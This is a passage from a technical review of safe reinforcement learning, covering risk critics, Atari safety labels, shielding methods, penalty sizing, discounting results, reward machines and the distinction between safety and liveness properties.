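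Measuring risk under the current policy can make an agent too cautious. Zhang and colleagues compare such an agent to a learner driver who keeps driving off narrow roads, concludes that they are dangerous, and never practises on them. Srinivasan and colleagues found a related problem when a critic learns from old data. The critic can rate a cautious action as unsafe because an earlier version of the agent did something risky afterwards. They therefore measure the risk of a policy that already avoids the actions the critic rejects.

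Zhang and colleagues instead train a second policy only to avoid failure, and let it take over whenever the critic rejects an action. The critic then measures risk under this recovery policy. The safest possible policy is never riskier than any other, so a critic based on it permits every action that a critic based on the current policy permits, and possibly more.

The better measure depends on who will act next. Risk under best play is right for finding the decision that made a failure unavoidable, or for deciding when a competent backup must take over. If there is no backup, it is far too optimistic, as in the example of the driver who never brakes. Even with a backup, the learned recovery policy may be worse than the best possible one. To be cautious, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure.

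The 2026 method of Fontanari and colleagues also measures risk under a given policy. Their robots are simulated, so they could check the labels directly by running the policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states, which is impossible with hospital patients. They then used the risk estimates to decide when a more careful policy should take over from a fast one. With disturbances as large as those in training, the Hopper robot completed an average of 97.2 out of 100 runs with the careful policy as a backup and 90.8 without it.

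### Missing failures and limited data

All these methods start from a list of failures, and none can add a failure missing from that list. If a researcher built the list for *Pitfall!* from negative rewards, the program would trace the states that lead to logs and pits. A state in which Harry is certain to die without losing points would get a value of 0, the safest possible. In *Assault*, a list of lost lives would mix the states that lead to overheating with those that lead to a missile hit.

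Even with a correct score-based label, the state or the stopping rule has to be adjusted. For a knockout in Boxing, the state has to include the number of points lost. In Ice Hockey, the run has to stop at the opponent's first goal. If play continued, each further goal would add another −1, and the values would measure the expected number of goals instead of the probability of conceding one.

Learning from a fixed set of records adds further errors, because a network has to estimate the value of actions that rarely or never occur in the data, and the Bellman equation uses the highest estimate. Fatemi and colleagues note that the resulting overestimates lead to fewer false alarms but more missed dead ends. Their use of the median avoids extreme estimates but changes what the label means. If one treatment would save a patient and the other 24 would be fatal, the median is −1, and the patient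 appears to be beyond help.

They also prove that the cap on actions still works with imperfect values if dead ends have the value −1, no value is above 0, and no value is higher than the one the Bellman equation would compute from the others. Overestimation breaks the last condition. If the values of dead ends have reached only −0.8, an action that is 80% likely to lead to a dead end or to failure gets a cap of up to 36% instead of 20%.

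Fatemi and colleagues did not test their flags on data from another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments that the networks marked as ones to avoid. Killian and colleagues used a newer database but made no causal claims about the treatments.

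## How trained agents fare against the Atari labels

Giacobbe and colleagues wrote their labels to find out whether agents that were good at Atari games also played them safely. In 2021 they checked seven trained agents against 43 properties from about 30 games. The agents had been trained only to raise the score, without the labels, so any safe behavior was a by-product of that training.

### The 2021 results

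The researchers ranked 29 learning algorithms by the number of games in which each was among the top five. They kept the highest-ranked ones that had trained agents available (Ape-X, A3C, IQN and Rainbow) and added the older DQN for comparison. Some algorithms had more than one implementation, so there were seven agents in total.

Each agent played from 30 starting states, which differed only in how long the player did nothing at the beginning. After that, both the game and the agent were deterministic, so one run from each start covered every possible outcome in this setup. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 runs were safe.

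Seven agents and 43 properties gave 301 analyses. The agent satisfied the property in 72 of them, or 24%.

| Result | Number of properties |
|---|---|
| Every agent satisfied the property | 4 |
| Some agents satisfied it | 15 |
| Every agent violated it | 24 |

The four properties in the top row account for 28 of the 72 successes. On the 15 properties where the agents differed, they succeeded in 44 of 105 analyses, or 42%.

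IQN had the largest number of safe runs, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%. Two implementations of DQN gave noticeably different results, so an agent's safety depended on more than the choice of algorithm.

Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that most agents satisfy most of the properties most of the time, with fairly rare violations. This is hard to reconcile with 72 successes out of 301, and it conflicts with their finding that in most analyses either all 30 runs were safe or none were.

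The conclusion may still be true of moments of play rather than whole runs. The runs lasted up to five minutes, or about 4,500 steps of four frames each. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one step out of 1,000 plays safely 99.9% of the time, but about 99% of its full-length runs contain at least one. The researchers took the all-or-nothing pattern as a sign that their properties were robust to noise, but long runs could produce the same pattern.

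### Shallow and minimal properties

Some of the 43 properties require near-perfect play, so even a careful agent may violate them. The researchers therefore picked out two groups of properties that they expected most agents to satisfy.

A property is shallow if, for every unsafe state in a run, the agent had a strategy for staying safe at most ten frames (about a sixth of a second) earlier. Overheating in Assault is shallow because the agent only has to stop firing. Stepping out of bounds in Double Dunk is also shallow because the player could have turned back a few frames earlier.

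A property is minimal if an agent must satisfy it to score at least 10% of the human reference level. One example is hitting at least one pin in Bowling. This property is not shallow, because the throw happens hundreds of frames before the miss it causes.

Three of the four properties that every agent satisfied were minimal. The agents did worse on the shallow properties. At least one agent violated each of three of them, and all seven agents let the cannon overheat in Assault. Yet some agents satisfied properties that people find hard, such as never losing a life, so difficulty for people was a poor guide to what the agents had learned.

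Giacobbe and colleagues also published a short extended abstract of the study, with slightly different numbers. It covers 42 properties and six agents. They call a property minimal if agents that act at random satisfy it more than half the time. The four minimal properties were the only ones that every trained agent satisfied.

### Does a higher score mean more safety?

The full paper reports a correlation of 0.69 between an agent's share of safe runs and its reward. This is fairly strong, and a developer might conclude that training for a higher score can also make an agent safer.

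Part of the correlation follows from how the properties are defined. At least seven of them concern points, goals or pins. In Boxing, for example, any run with a positive final score satisfies `lose`, which only requires the agent not to finish behind. The minimal properties also contribute because, by the full paper's definition, any agent that reaches 10% of the human level must have satisfied them.

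A fairer test would leave out both groups and compare scores with the remaining labels, such as those for overheating and collisions. The paper gives a single correlation for all the properties together. Every agent violated 24 of the properties, whatever its score, though agents with higher scores may have violated them in fewer runs.

The rewards are also averages, so an agent that makes an unsafe mistake in one run out of 30 can still outscore one that never does.

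### Bounded-prescience shielding

The researchers then tried to repair the agents without retraining them. Their bounded-prescience shield uses the emulator to look a fixed number of steps, H, into the future. At each step of the game, it does the following:

1. It saves the game and simulates the agent's preferred action, followed by the agent's own choices, for H steps.
2. If the labelling function marks none of the simulated states as unsafe, the shield restores the game and lets the agent act.
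3. Otherwise, it goes back and tries other continuations. If no continuation of an action stays safe for H steps, the shield forbids that action and moves on to the agent's next preference.
4. If it has to forbid every action, it returns to the agent's original choice.

Suppose the cannon in Assault is one shot away from overheating, and the agent ranks firing first and moving left second. Every simulated future that begins with a shot overheats the cannon, so the shield blocks firing. Moving left has a safe continuation, so the agent moves left.

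With n possible actions and a bound of H, the shield may have to check up to n^H futures. Atari's 18 actions give 18⁵ = 1,889,568 futures for H = 5 and more than 3.5 trillion for H = 10. The shield usually checks far fewer, because the first future is safe most of the time and it can stop there. It also stores unsafe futures from one step to the next. The worst case is a dead end, where no future is safe and the shield has to check them all.

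If every dead end leads to a failure in fewer than H steps, an agent that starts outside a dead end never fails under the shield. The shield forbids any action that enters a dead end, because no continuation stays safe for H steps. Every state outside a dead end has at least one action that avoids dead ends, and the shield allows that action.

Shallow properties meet this condition even for small H. Giacobbe and colleagues report that a bound of three steps fixed every violated property they considered simple. If a step lasts four frames, three steps cover 12 frames, slightly more than the ten in the definition.

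With the shield at H = 5, DQN and IQN both satisfied all the shallow properties. The shield also removed the remaining violations of some harder properties that an agent had already satisfied in most of its runs, but it made no difference to many others. DQN had no safe runs for 26 of the 43 properties, with or without the shield, and IQN had none for 21. In the extended abstract, the shield reduced the number of properties that every agent violated from 24 to 22.

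In Bowling, by the time the shield detects that the ball will miss the pins, the throw is long past and no action can change the result. To catch a bad throw 200 frames before the miss, the shield would have to search 50 steps ahead, through at least 10^62 possible futures.

The shielded agents earned only marginally higher rewards on average, so safety is probably not a major cause of high scores. The researchers suggest that ordinary training leaves the violations in place because an agent that learns from the score gains little by removing them.

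The shield also depends on the game being predictable. With ALE's current default settings, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so an agent that has just fired and must now stop to avoid overheating may fire again. A shield that simulates only the chosen actions would not account for these repeats. The 72 successes depend on predictability too, because 30 safe runs cover every possibility only in the study's setup. In a game with randomness, 30 safe runs out of 30 would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

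### Shielding with a learned model

Outside video games, an agent rarely has a perfect simulator that it can save and restore. In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli removed the need for one with approximate model-based shielding. They kept the Atari labels but replaced the emulator with DreamerV3, which learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next.

Before each action, the program samples 512 possible futures from the world model, each 15 steps long, in which the agent's reward-seeking policy stays in control. Safety critics then estimate the costs beyond those 15 steps, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses the action instead.

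The threshold of 99% comes from two settings. Goodall and Belardinelli wanted the probability of a violation within the look-ahead to be at most Δ = 0.1, and they allowed an error of ε = 0.09 in the estimate. The estimated probability of safety therefore has to be at least

1 − Δ + ε = 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99

If the world model were perfect, the number of samples m needed to keep the error within ε, except with probability δ, would be

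m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, this requires 328 samples, so 512 are more than enough. The proof for a learned model also assumes that, in every state, the model's predicted probabilities of what comes next differ from the true ones by at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps the model looks ahead. With n = 30, the limit is 0.003. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption "quite strong", and they do not check it in their experiments.

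Bounded-prescience shielding, the 2021 method, allows an action if any safe continuation exists, whereas the 2023 shield allows it only if the current policy would probably stay safe afterwards. This can make the 2023 shield too cautious.

The experiments covered five games, with one safety formula for each.

| Game | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | ¬hit ∧ ¬overheat | Avoid being hit and do not overheat |
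| Double Dunk | ¬out-of-bounds ∧ ¬shoot-bf-clear | Stay on the court and clear the ball before shooting |
| Enduro | ¬crash-car | Do not crash into another car |
| Kung-Fu Master | ¬lose-life ∧ ¬energy-loss | Do not lose a life or energy |
| Seaquest | (surface ⇒ diver) ∧ ¬hit ∧ ¬out-of-oxygen | Surface only with a diver, avoid being hit and do not run out of oxygen |

Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent for 10 million steps. They compared their method with plain DreamerV3 and with a version of DreamerV3 that turns the labels into an adjustable penalty. Plain DreamerV3, IQN and Rainbow did not use the labels. Each cell in the next table gives the agent's best score in a single episode, followed by its total violations during training.

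| Game | DreamerV3 | With shield | With penalty | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 14,738 / 18,745 | 44,467 / 12,638 | 19,832 / 16,802 | 9,959 / 24,462 | 9,632 / 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 24 / 877,499 | 24 / 66,248 | 24 / 359,018 | 24 / 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | 2,369 / 167,933 | 2,367 / 132,147 | 2,365 / 174,217 | 2,375 / 129,012 | 2,383 / 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 97,000 / 427,476 | 117,200 / 10,936 | 97,200 / 567,559 | 51,600 / 284,909 | 59,500 / 612,762 |
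| Seaquest | 4,860 / 73,641 | 145,550 / 40,147 | 1,940 / 64,679 | 34,150 / 53,516 | 1,900 / 67,101 |

The shielded agent had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in all five games. The reduction was 97% in Kung-Fu Master and 92% in Double Dunk, but only 45% in Seaquest, 33% in Assault and 21% in Enduro. The agent with the penalty also had access to the labels, but it had more violations than plain DreamerV3 in Enduro and Kung-Fu Master. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the penalty method needs more careful tuning.

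The shield succeeded except in Enduro, where IQN and Rainbow had fewer violations than the shielded agent, although neither used the labels. Goodall and Belardinelli have no firm explanation but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to this game.

The table also gives little evidence that agents with higher scores are safer. In Kung-Fu Master, Rainbow's best score was 15% higher than IQN's, but Rainbow had more than twice as many violations.

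All these numbers come from a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run, including a network's starting weights. Another seed could give a different result, especially for a best score. In an earlier version of the work, Goodall and Belardinelli used DreamerV2, the previous generation of the system, and a stricter formula for Seaquest. In that version, the shield cut violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score fell from 11,400 to 7,040, whereas the best score rose thirtyfold in the later experiment.

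### Shielding research in 2025 and 2026

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, retested the 2023 method on Seaquest with more seeds (five) and a similar safety requirement. The shielded agent's average return was 2,350, compared with 2,440 for plain DreamerV3. Its violation rate was 4.2 per 10,000, compared with 5.3, a difference small enough to be chance. The 2026 paper reports average returns and violation rates instead of best scores and totals, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Even so, the earlier thirtyfold increase in score now looks like an unusual run.

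The shields did much better on another requirement, that the submarine surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Plain DreamerV3 had a violation rate of 17.9 per 10,000, compared with 2.0 for the 2023 method and 2.5 for the new method, RecReg. Both shielded agents had average returns at least as high as plain DreamerV3's. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the first requirement is close to ideal play, so an agent that pursues the score largely satisfies it anyway. The diver requirement is less closely tied to the score, so a shield has more violations to prevent.

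This rule also needs memory, because a single frame does not show how long ago the submarine picked up a diver. In small environments, RecReg adds a memory of past events to the state, similar to the counter for punches in Boxing. In Seaquest, it uses such a memory only to compute the cost labels. The agent relies on the world model, which keeps its own summary of past frames and learns to predict the costs from it. Like the critic of Zhang and colleagues, RecReg measures risk assuming that the backup policy will take over after the next action.

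RecReg is proven to keep the total probability of a violation below a chosen limit if the risks allowed at each step add up to no more than that limit. The Seaquest experiments allowed a risk of 0.01 per step in episodes of up to 27,000 steps. These risks can add up to 270, far above 1, so the proof does not apply, and the evidence for RecReg on Atari is purely experimental.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for environments with unknown transition probabilities. Suppose an action has led to a failure in 3 trials out of 100 and the limit is 5%. A shield that uses the 3% estimate would allow the action, although the true risk could plausibly be 8%. The paper's shield instead computes a range of probabilities that very likely contains the true one and plans for the worst case within it. It becomes less restrictive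 as more data narrow the range.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model or simulator. Its agent has a budget for future costs, and a learned critic estimates how much of it each action would use. The budget limits the average cost, so the agent may sometimes take a risky action that an ordinary shield would always forbid. The paper's bound on the average cost also depends on the critic's accuracy.

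*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that adds a shield to an ordinary training program in a few lines of code. The user still has to supply a model of the environment and a safety property, and the method works only for small state spaces. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery ground next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, whereas with one it earned a high reward early on and fell in only a few times.

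None of these four papers addresses how to discover which states are unsafe. RecReg and the robust shield take a labelling function as given, and ProSh takes a cost function. TempestPy comes closest to removing the work of labelling, because it also provides grid environments that generate their own models with the lava already marked. The lava is marked because the people who built the environments decided in advance that it was unsafe.

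## Whether a safety property can be written as a reward

The previous sections covered which safety labels a given reward can provide. Designers often face the reverse problem of finding a reward that will lead an agent to respect a given safety property. A reward succeeds if every policy that maximizes expected return also minimizes the probability of violating the property.

The undiscounted reward of Fatemi and colleagues, −1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, meets this condition. But this reward alone gives an agent no reason to do anything useful, and once a designer adds a reward for the task, the size of the penalty matters. Most training methods also discount future rewards, which causes another problem that a larger penalty does not solve.

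### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route that pays 1 or a risky route that pays 10. On the risky route it crashes with probability p, in which case it gets a penalty of C instead of the 10. The safe route has the higher expected return if

10(1 − p) − pC < 1, which means C > 9/p − 10

| Probability of a crash | The penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80 |
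| 1 in 100 | 890 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,990 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,999,990 |

If a designer tests a penalty of 1,000 on a route with a 1% risk, the robot chooses the safe route instead, but with the same penalty and a 0.1% risk it chooses the risky one. Any fixed penalty C fails once the risk p is below 9/(C + 10), so no single penalty works for every environment.

It may seem sensible to accept a one-in-a-million risk for nine extra points, but a safety property allows no such trade.

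*The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on balancing an AI agent's autonomy against human oversight, contains a theorem with the same dependence on risk. If every unsafe policy commits a violation with probability at least η, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe. The paper's bound on that penalty is proportional to 1/η.

### Computing a sufficient penalty

Several papers calculate a sufficient penalty from known features of the environment. *ROSARL* (2023) does so for tasks in which every run ends and entering an unsafe state ends it at once. If the task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the paper's bound on the penalty is

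(R_max − R_min) × D / κ

D, the diameter, is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish a run. κ, the controllability, is the smallest nonzero difference in failure probability between any two policies. The formula compares the most that a riskier policy could gain in task rewards over a safer one, about (R_max − R_min) × D, with the least that it could lose in expected penalty, κ times the penalty.

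In the route example, the rewards range from 1 to 10, a run lasts one step, and κ is p. The bound is therefore 9/p, or 90 for a 10% risk and 900 for a 1% risk. Both values are sufficient but 10 higher than necessary.

*ROSARL* describes its bound as exact and states that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy. The route example contradicts this. With a 10% risk and a penalty of 85, the risky route is worth 9 − 8.5 = 0.5, so the robot already prefers the safe one. A poster on the same work, also titled *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), makes the weaker claim that the smallest sufficient penalty lies between two bounds. It adds that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

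In practice, the agent uses a rough estimate of the penalty. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which the agent records the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. This is easy to add to an existing training method, but the penalty can be much too small. In the route example, accurate state values lie between 0 and 10, so the penalty would be at most 10, and a robot facing a 10% risk would still take the risky route.

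The estimate worked better in the 2023 experiments. In a grid with lava, the researchers varied how often the agent slipped. The agent learned a small penalty when it never slipped, and a larger penalty and longer, safer routes when it slipped often. In a simulated robot task, the method had a much lower failure rate than two methods that limit a cost signal, even with their limit set to zero, but it also earned lower returns. *ROSARL* notes that its agents are very averse to risk and that the method treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts as much as hitting a baby.

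Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, derived a penalty for discounted rewards. Runtime assurance resembles shielding: a switch decides at each step whether an experimental controller or a trusted backup operates a vehicle. For a deterministic environment with n states and rewards between 0 and r_max, they set the penalty for an unsafe state to

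C = r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

The proof considers only policies that always take the same action in a given state, because at least one optimal policy is of this kind. Within n steps, such a policy must revisit a state, and it then repeats the same loop forever. If it ever reaches an unsafe state, it therefore does so within the first n steps. Even after discounting, that penalty is larger than r_max/(1 − γ), the most the other rewards could add up to. Every unsafe policy of this kind therefore has a negative return, while every safe policy has a return of at least 0. This means a safe policy exists exactly when the best return is at least 0. If none exists, the theorem doesn't identify the least dangerous policy.

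With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 273 for 100 states and 2.3 million for 1,000 states. Random transitions make it far larger because the result must also be divided by the probability of the least likely n-step path. If the rarest transition has a probability of 0.1, that path's probability could be as low as 0.1ⁿ. For 100 states, the penalty could then be about 10¹⁰², which is too large to use in practice.

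Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum episode length, 150 or 400 steps, in their experiments with simulated cars and aircraft. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a reward of 1 per step, the formula gives penalties of about 424 and 1,485. The trained switch caused no violations in the tests, including some with starting conditions absent from its training. In most scenarios, it also used the experimental controller more than either of two look-ahead methods did, often by more than 50%.

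The penalty was only partly responsible for the safe policies. The researchers also tested the switch after each round of training and kept the best safe version. In one scenario, they needed a network with twice as many units per layer to get any safe policy. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is safe, but training may not find it.

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) relies on a different feature, the number of steps within which an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state. In each case, someone has to know something about the environment's transitions before training.

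### Why discounting hides late failures

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied whether a better-designed reward could remove the need for this knowledge. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a procedure that takes the states, actions, starting state, labels and required property, and returns a reward. The procedure may not use the transition probabilities, because a learning agent doesn't know them. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal under the reward must also have the highest possible probability of satisfying the property.

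They prove that no such translation to discounted rewards exists for reachability, the requirement that the agent eventually reach a target state. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history. They add that the proof is easy to modify for safety.

For example, suppose a robot has to choose one of two sites and stay there forever. It has a 1% chance of crashing on the way to the remote site, but cannot crash once it arrives. The local site requires no journey, but the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at every step there. The only reward is −1 for a crash, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

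| Choice | Probability of ever crashing | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Remote site | 1% | −0.01 |
| Local site | 100% | about −0.0001 |

The robot gets a higher return by choosing the local site, where it is certain to crash eventually. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor. A discount factor above about 0.9999 would make the remote site better, but if the local risk were one in a billion per step, the discount factor would have to be above about 0.9999999. For any discount factor below 1, a small enough local risk makes the local site better again.

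The general proof has to cover every possible reward, not just this one. Take any reward between 0 and 1 per step, with any amount of memory, and compare two versions of the environment:

1. In the first version, the robot always crashes on the way to the remote site and never crashes at the local site. Staying local is the only safe choice, so it must have a higher return than crashing on the way. Call the difference ε.
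2. In the second version, the robot has a tiny probability q of reaching the remote site safely, and a tiny probability δ of crashing at each step at the local site.

No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the change in q raises the remote site's return by at most q/(1 − γ), which is less than ε/2 if q is small enough. If δ is also small enough, a crash at the local site almost always comes so late that it lowers the return by less than ε/2. The local site therefore still has the higher return. But the robot is now certain to crash at the local site, whereas at the remote site it has a probability q of staying safe forever. The translation gives both versions the same reward, which is correct for the first but wrong for the second. Potential-based shaping would not help, since it never changes which policies are best.

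The proof depends on rewards being bounded. If a crash at step t had a reward of −1/γᵗ, the discount would cancel, and the expected return would be minus the probability of failure, as it is without discounting. This is possible in principle for a Boxing match of 1,200 steps, though with γ = 0.99 the penalty would have to grow from 1 to about 173,000. In an endless task, it would grow without limit.

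One could also object that a crash expected after a million steps hardly matters if the robot will be scrapped long before then. The requirement is then to avoid a crash during the robot's working life. This property has a time limit, and an undiscounted penalty can express it. The theorem applies to tasks with no known end.

Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the problem in *RECREG* by discounting only in states labelled unsafe. Time spent in safe states then doesn't reduce the cost of a later violation. If a violated property stays violated, every violation has the same total cost no matter when it happens, so the policy with the lowest expected cost is the safest one. This is consistent with Alur and colleagues' theorem, which applies only when the discount factor is below 1 in every state.

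### Averaging over an endless run

Another way to prevent late failures from shrinking is to replace the discounted sum with the limit-average reward, which is the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit:

limit average = the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ)/t as t grows

The rewards in any finite stretch at the start of an endless run do not affect this average. For policies whose average never settles, Alur and colleagues use the lowest level to which it keeps returning.

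They combine the limit average with a reward machine, which is a reward function with a finite memory. The machine is in one of a fixed number of states. After each step, it gives a reward and moves to a new state, and both can depend on its current state and on what just happened. The punch counter in Boxing is the same kind of memory, but it was used to compute a label instead of a reward.

For a safety property, two internal states are enough:

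| Internal state | Reward per step | Next internal state |
|---|---|---|
| No violation so far | 1 | "Violated" after a violation, otherwise unchanged |
| Violated | 0 | Always unchanged |

The average reward is 1 for a run without a violation and 0 for a run with one, even if the violation comes after a million steps, because infinitely many zeros follow it. A policy's expected average therefore equals its probability of staying safe. In the example, the remote site gets 0.99 and the local site gets 0, which is the correct order. The same machine works for all transition probabilities, so it is an optimality-preserving translation.

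The memory is necessary if the agent can leave an unsafe state. Without it, a robot that drives through a flower bed once and then returns to the path would have the same long-run average as one that never left the path.

The limit average is also unaffected by anything that happens only a finite number of times. A robot that takes a year to start work gets the same average as one that starts at once. Designers who care about speed need to reward it separately, which again raises the question of how large the rewards should be relative to each other.

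### Why some properties need a map of the environment

The two-state machine works for safety and, with the rewards swapped, for reachability, but it doesn't extend to every requirement. Suppose a robot must visit a charging station infinitely often. This isn't a safety property, since the robot could always return later. An abstract reward machine receives only labels, such as "at the station" or "not at the station", and has to work in every environment that uses them. Alur and colleagues prove that no such machine can express the charging requirement with limit-average rewards.

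Suppose a robot must keep returning to a station, and a reward machine gives it a reward of 1 for each step at the station and 0 for each step elsewhere. A long circuit that passes the station once every 1,000 steps always satisfies the requirement, but its average reward is only 0.001. Another option gives the robot a 50% chance of staying at the station forever and a 50% chance of never returning. Its expected average reward is 0.5, so a robot maximizing average reward would choose it, although it has only a 50% chance of satisfying the requirement.

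The designer could let the machine keep giving reward for some time after each visit. If it does so for 1,000 steps, a circuit of a million steps causes the same problem. If it does so forever, a robot that visits only once receives the full average reward. A machine with finite memory that receives only labels cannot distinguish a robot on a very long circuit from one that will never come back.

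Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could succeed. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that it can. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a formal language for requirements such as "always", "eventually" and "infinitely often", and ω-regular objectives are a broader class that includes these requirements.

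They first show that some requirements need memory, even if all the transition probabilities are known. For example, a car can either wait at home or drive to a petrol station and back, and it must visit the station exactly once. A car that visits once and then waits at home forever meets this requirement, while a car that always waits at home does not. A reward without memory gives both cars the same amount for waiting, so their limit averages are equal.

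The general translation uses a reward machine that remembers every transition so far, which gives it a partial map of the environment. For each possible map, the translation identifies loops in which the agent could stay forever while satisfying the requirement, with one prescribed action per state. The machine gives a reward of 1 while the agent follows such a loop. If the agent departs from the prescribed action, the rewards stop and can resume only after the agent discovers a new transition.

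The robot earns nothing on its first trip around the long circuit because the map is incomplete. After that, the map contains a loop that passes the station, so the robot earns 1 at every step, however far away the station is. Its average reward approaches 1, which is better than the 50% gamble.

The map may be wrong at first because a loop may have an exit that the agent has not yet seen. In the meantime, the machine will give reward for the loop by mistake. If the agent stays in the loop, it will almost certainly find the exit eventually. There are only finitely many transitions to discover, so the mistaken rewards stop after a finite time and don't affect the long-run average reward.

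This result is compatible with the earlier impossibility theorem because the machine receives the states and actions instead of only their labels. The machine still doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but it can be very large. With 100 possible transitions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible maps, and the agent may have to learn what to do under each. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, a much smaller machine is enough.

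### What learning can guarantee

A correct reward doesn't ensure that an agent can learn the best policy in a reasonable time. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With high probability, they output a clearly inferior policy fewer times than a limit that can be calculated in advance. The limit depends on the number of states and actions and on the desired accuracy, but not on the transition probabilities.

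Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety properties. Suppose a robot must choose between two machines that look equally reliable. One never breaks down, and the other has a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking down at each step. After 10,000 trials, there is still a 90% chance that the robot has seen no breakdown, in which case the data doesn't show which machine is faulty. Yet over an endless run, the faulty machine is certain to break down. More trials would settle this case, but for any number of trials fixed in advance, there is a risk too small to detect.

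Discounting avoids this difficulty because small changes in the transition probabilities change discounted returns only slightly. This insensitivity also makes discounted rewards unsuitable for expressing safety over an endless run.

An algorithm can still learn the best policy eventually if it has no deadline. Le and colleagues do this by solving a series of discounted problems. In round k, their algorithm uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and an allowed error of 1/k, and it may fail with probability 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. No single discount factor works for every environment, but a rising one eventually becomes high enough for any given environment. In the example with the two sites, the discount factor passes the required 0.9999 after about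 10,000 rounds.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't use rewards. The algorithm guesses the smallest nonzero transition probability, because knowing it would make PAC learning possible. In stage k, the guess, the allowed error and the probability of failure are all 1/2ᵏ. The algorithm simulates the environment, builds a partial model with cautious estimates of the probabilities, and calculates the best policy for that model. Once the guess is low enough and the allowed error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any stage that succeeds yields an exactly optimal policy.

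The paper covers only reachability, but safety can be reduced to it. In a finite environment, the best chance of staying safe forever equals the best chance of reaching the region where the agent can avoid failure with certainty. In the example, this region is the remote site.

Palasamudram and colleagues call their guarantee significantly stronger than that of Le and colleagues, which they describe as convergence in value only. That description understates the earlier theorem, which also states that all policies are optimal from some round on. The 2026 paper instead improves on the earlier work by expressing the decisive stage in terms of the environment's probabilities and by testing the algorithm on standard benchmarks, where optimal policies appeared quickly.

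The agent still cannot tell when it has reached that stage. If the smallest transition probability is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onward, but an agent that doesn't know this probability can't know that it must wait until stage 20.

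## Safety requirements that the score of one run cannot settle

A designer could make up for what the score in Assault leaves out by reporting overheating separately. But for some requirements, no improvement to the score would help, because they depend on what happens after the recording stops, on other runs, or on moves that the agent never made.

### Requirements without a deadline

"The robot eventually recharges" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good happens sooner or later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as the set of runs that satisfy it. Their definitions of safety and liveness differ in what a finite history can show:

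safety: if a run violates P, it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair

liveness: every finite history has some continuation that satisfies P

A correct labelling function for a liveness property can therefore never return "unsafe". If a robot has stood beside its charger for a million steps without plugging in, it could still plug in at the next step, so its history does not yet violate the property. The same holds at every later step. If the robot never recharges, the complete run violates the property, but the violation doesn't occur at any particular step. Rewarding each recharge wouldn't help, because a long series of zeros doesn't show that the next reward will also be zero.

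A reward can still make an agent pursue such a goal, as the map-building reward machine of Le, Wagner and colleagues does, but a label has to be correct at a specific step.

Many requirements are partly safety and partly liveness. "Reach the charger without leaving the corridor first" combines the safety property of not leaving the corridor before reaching the charger with the liveness property of eventually reaching it. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every run in which it never becomes too late to satisfy P. A label can mark the step when it becomes too late, but it cannot detect a run that could always still satisfy P but never does.

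The definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including ones that are impossible in the environment. If the robot's battery goes flat far from the charger, someone who knows the environment can label that state a dead end, but the robot parked beside its charger would still never get an "unsafe" label.

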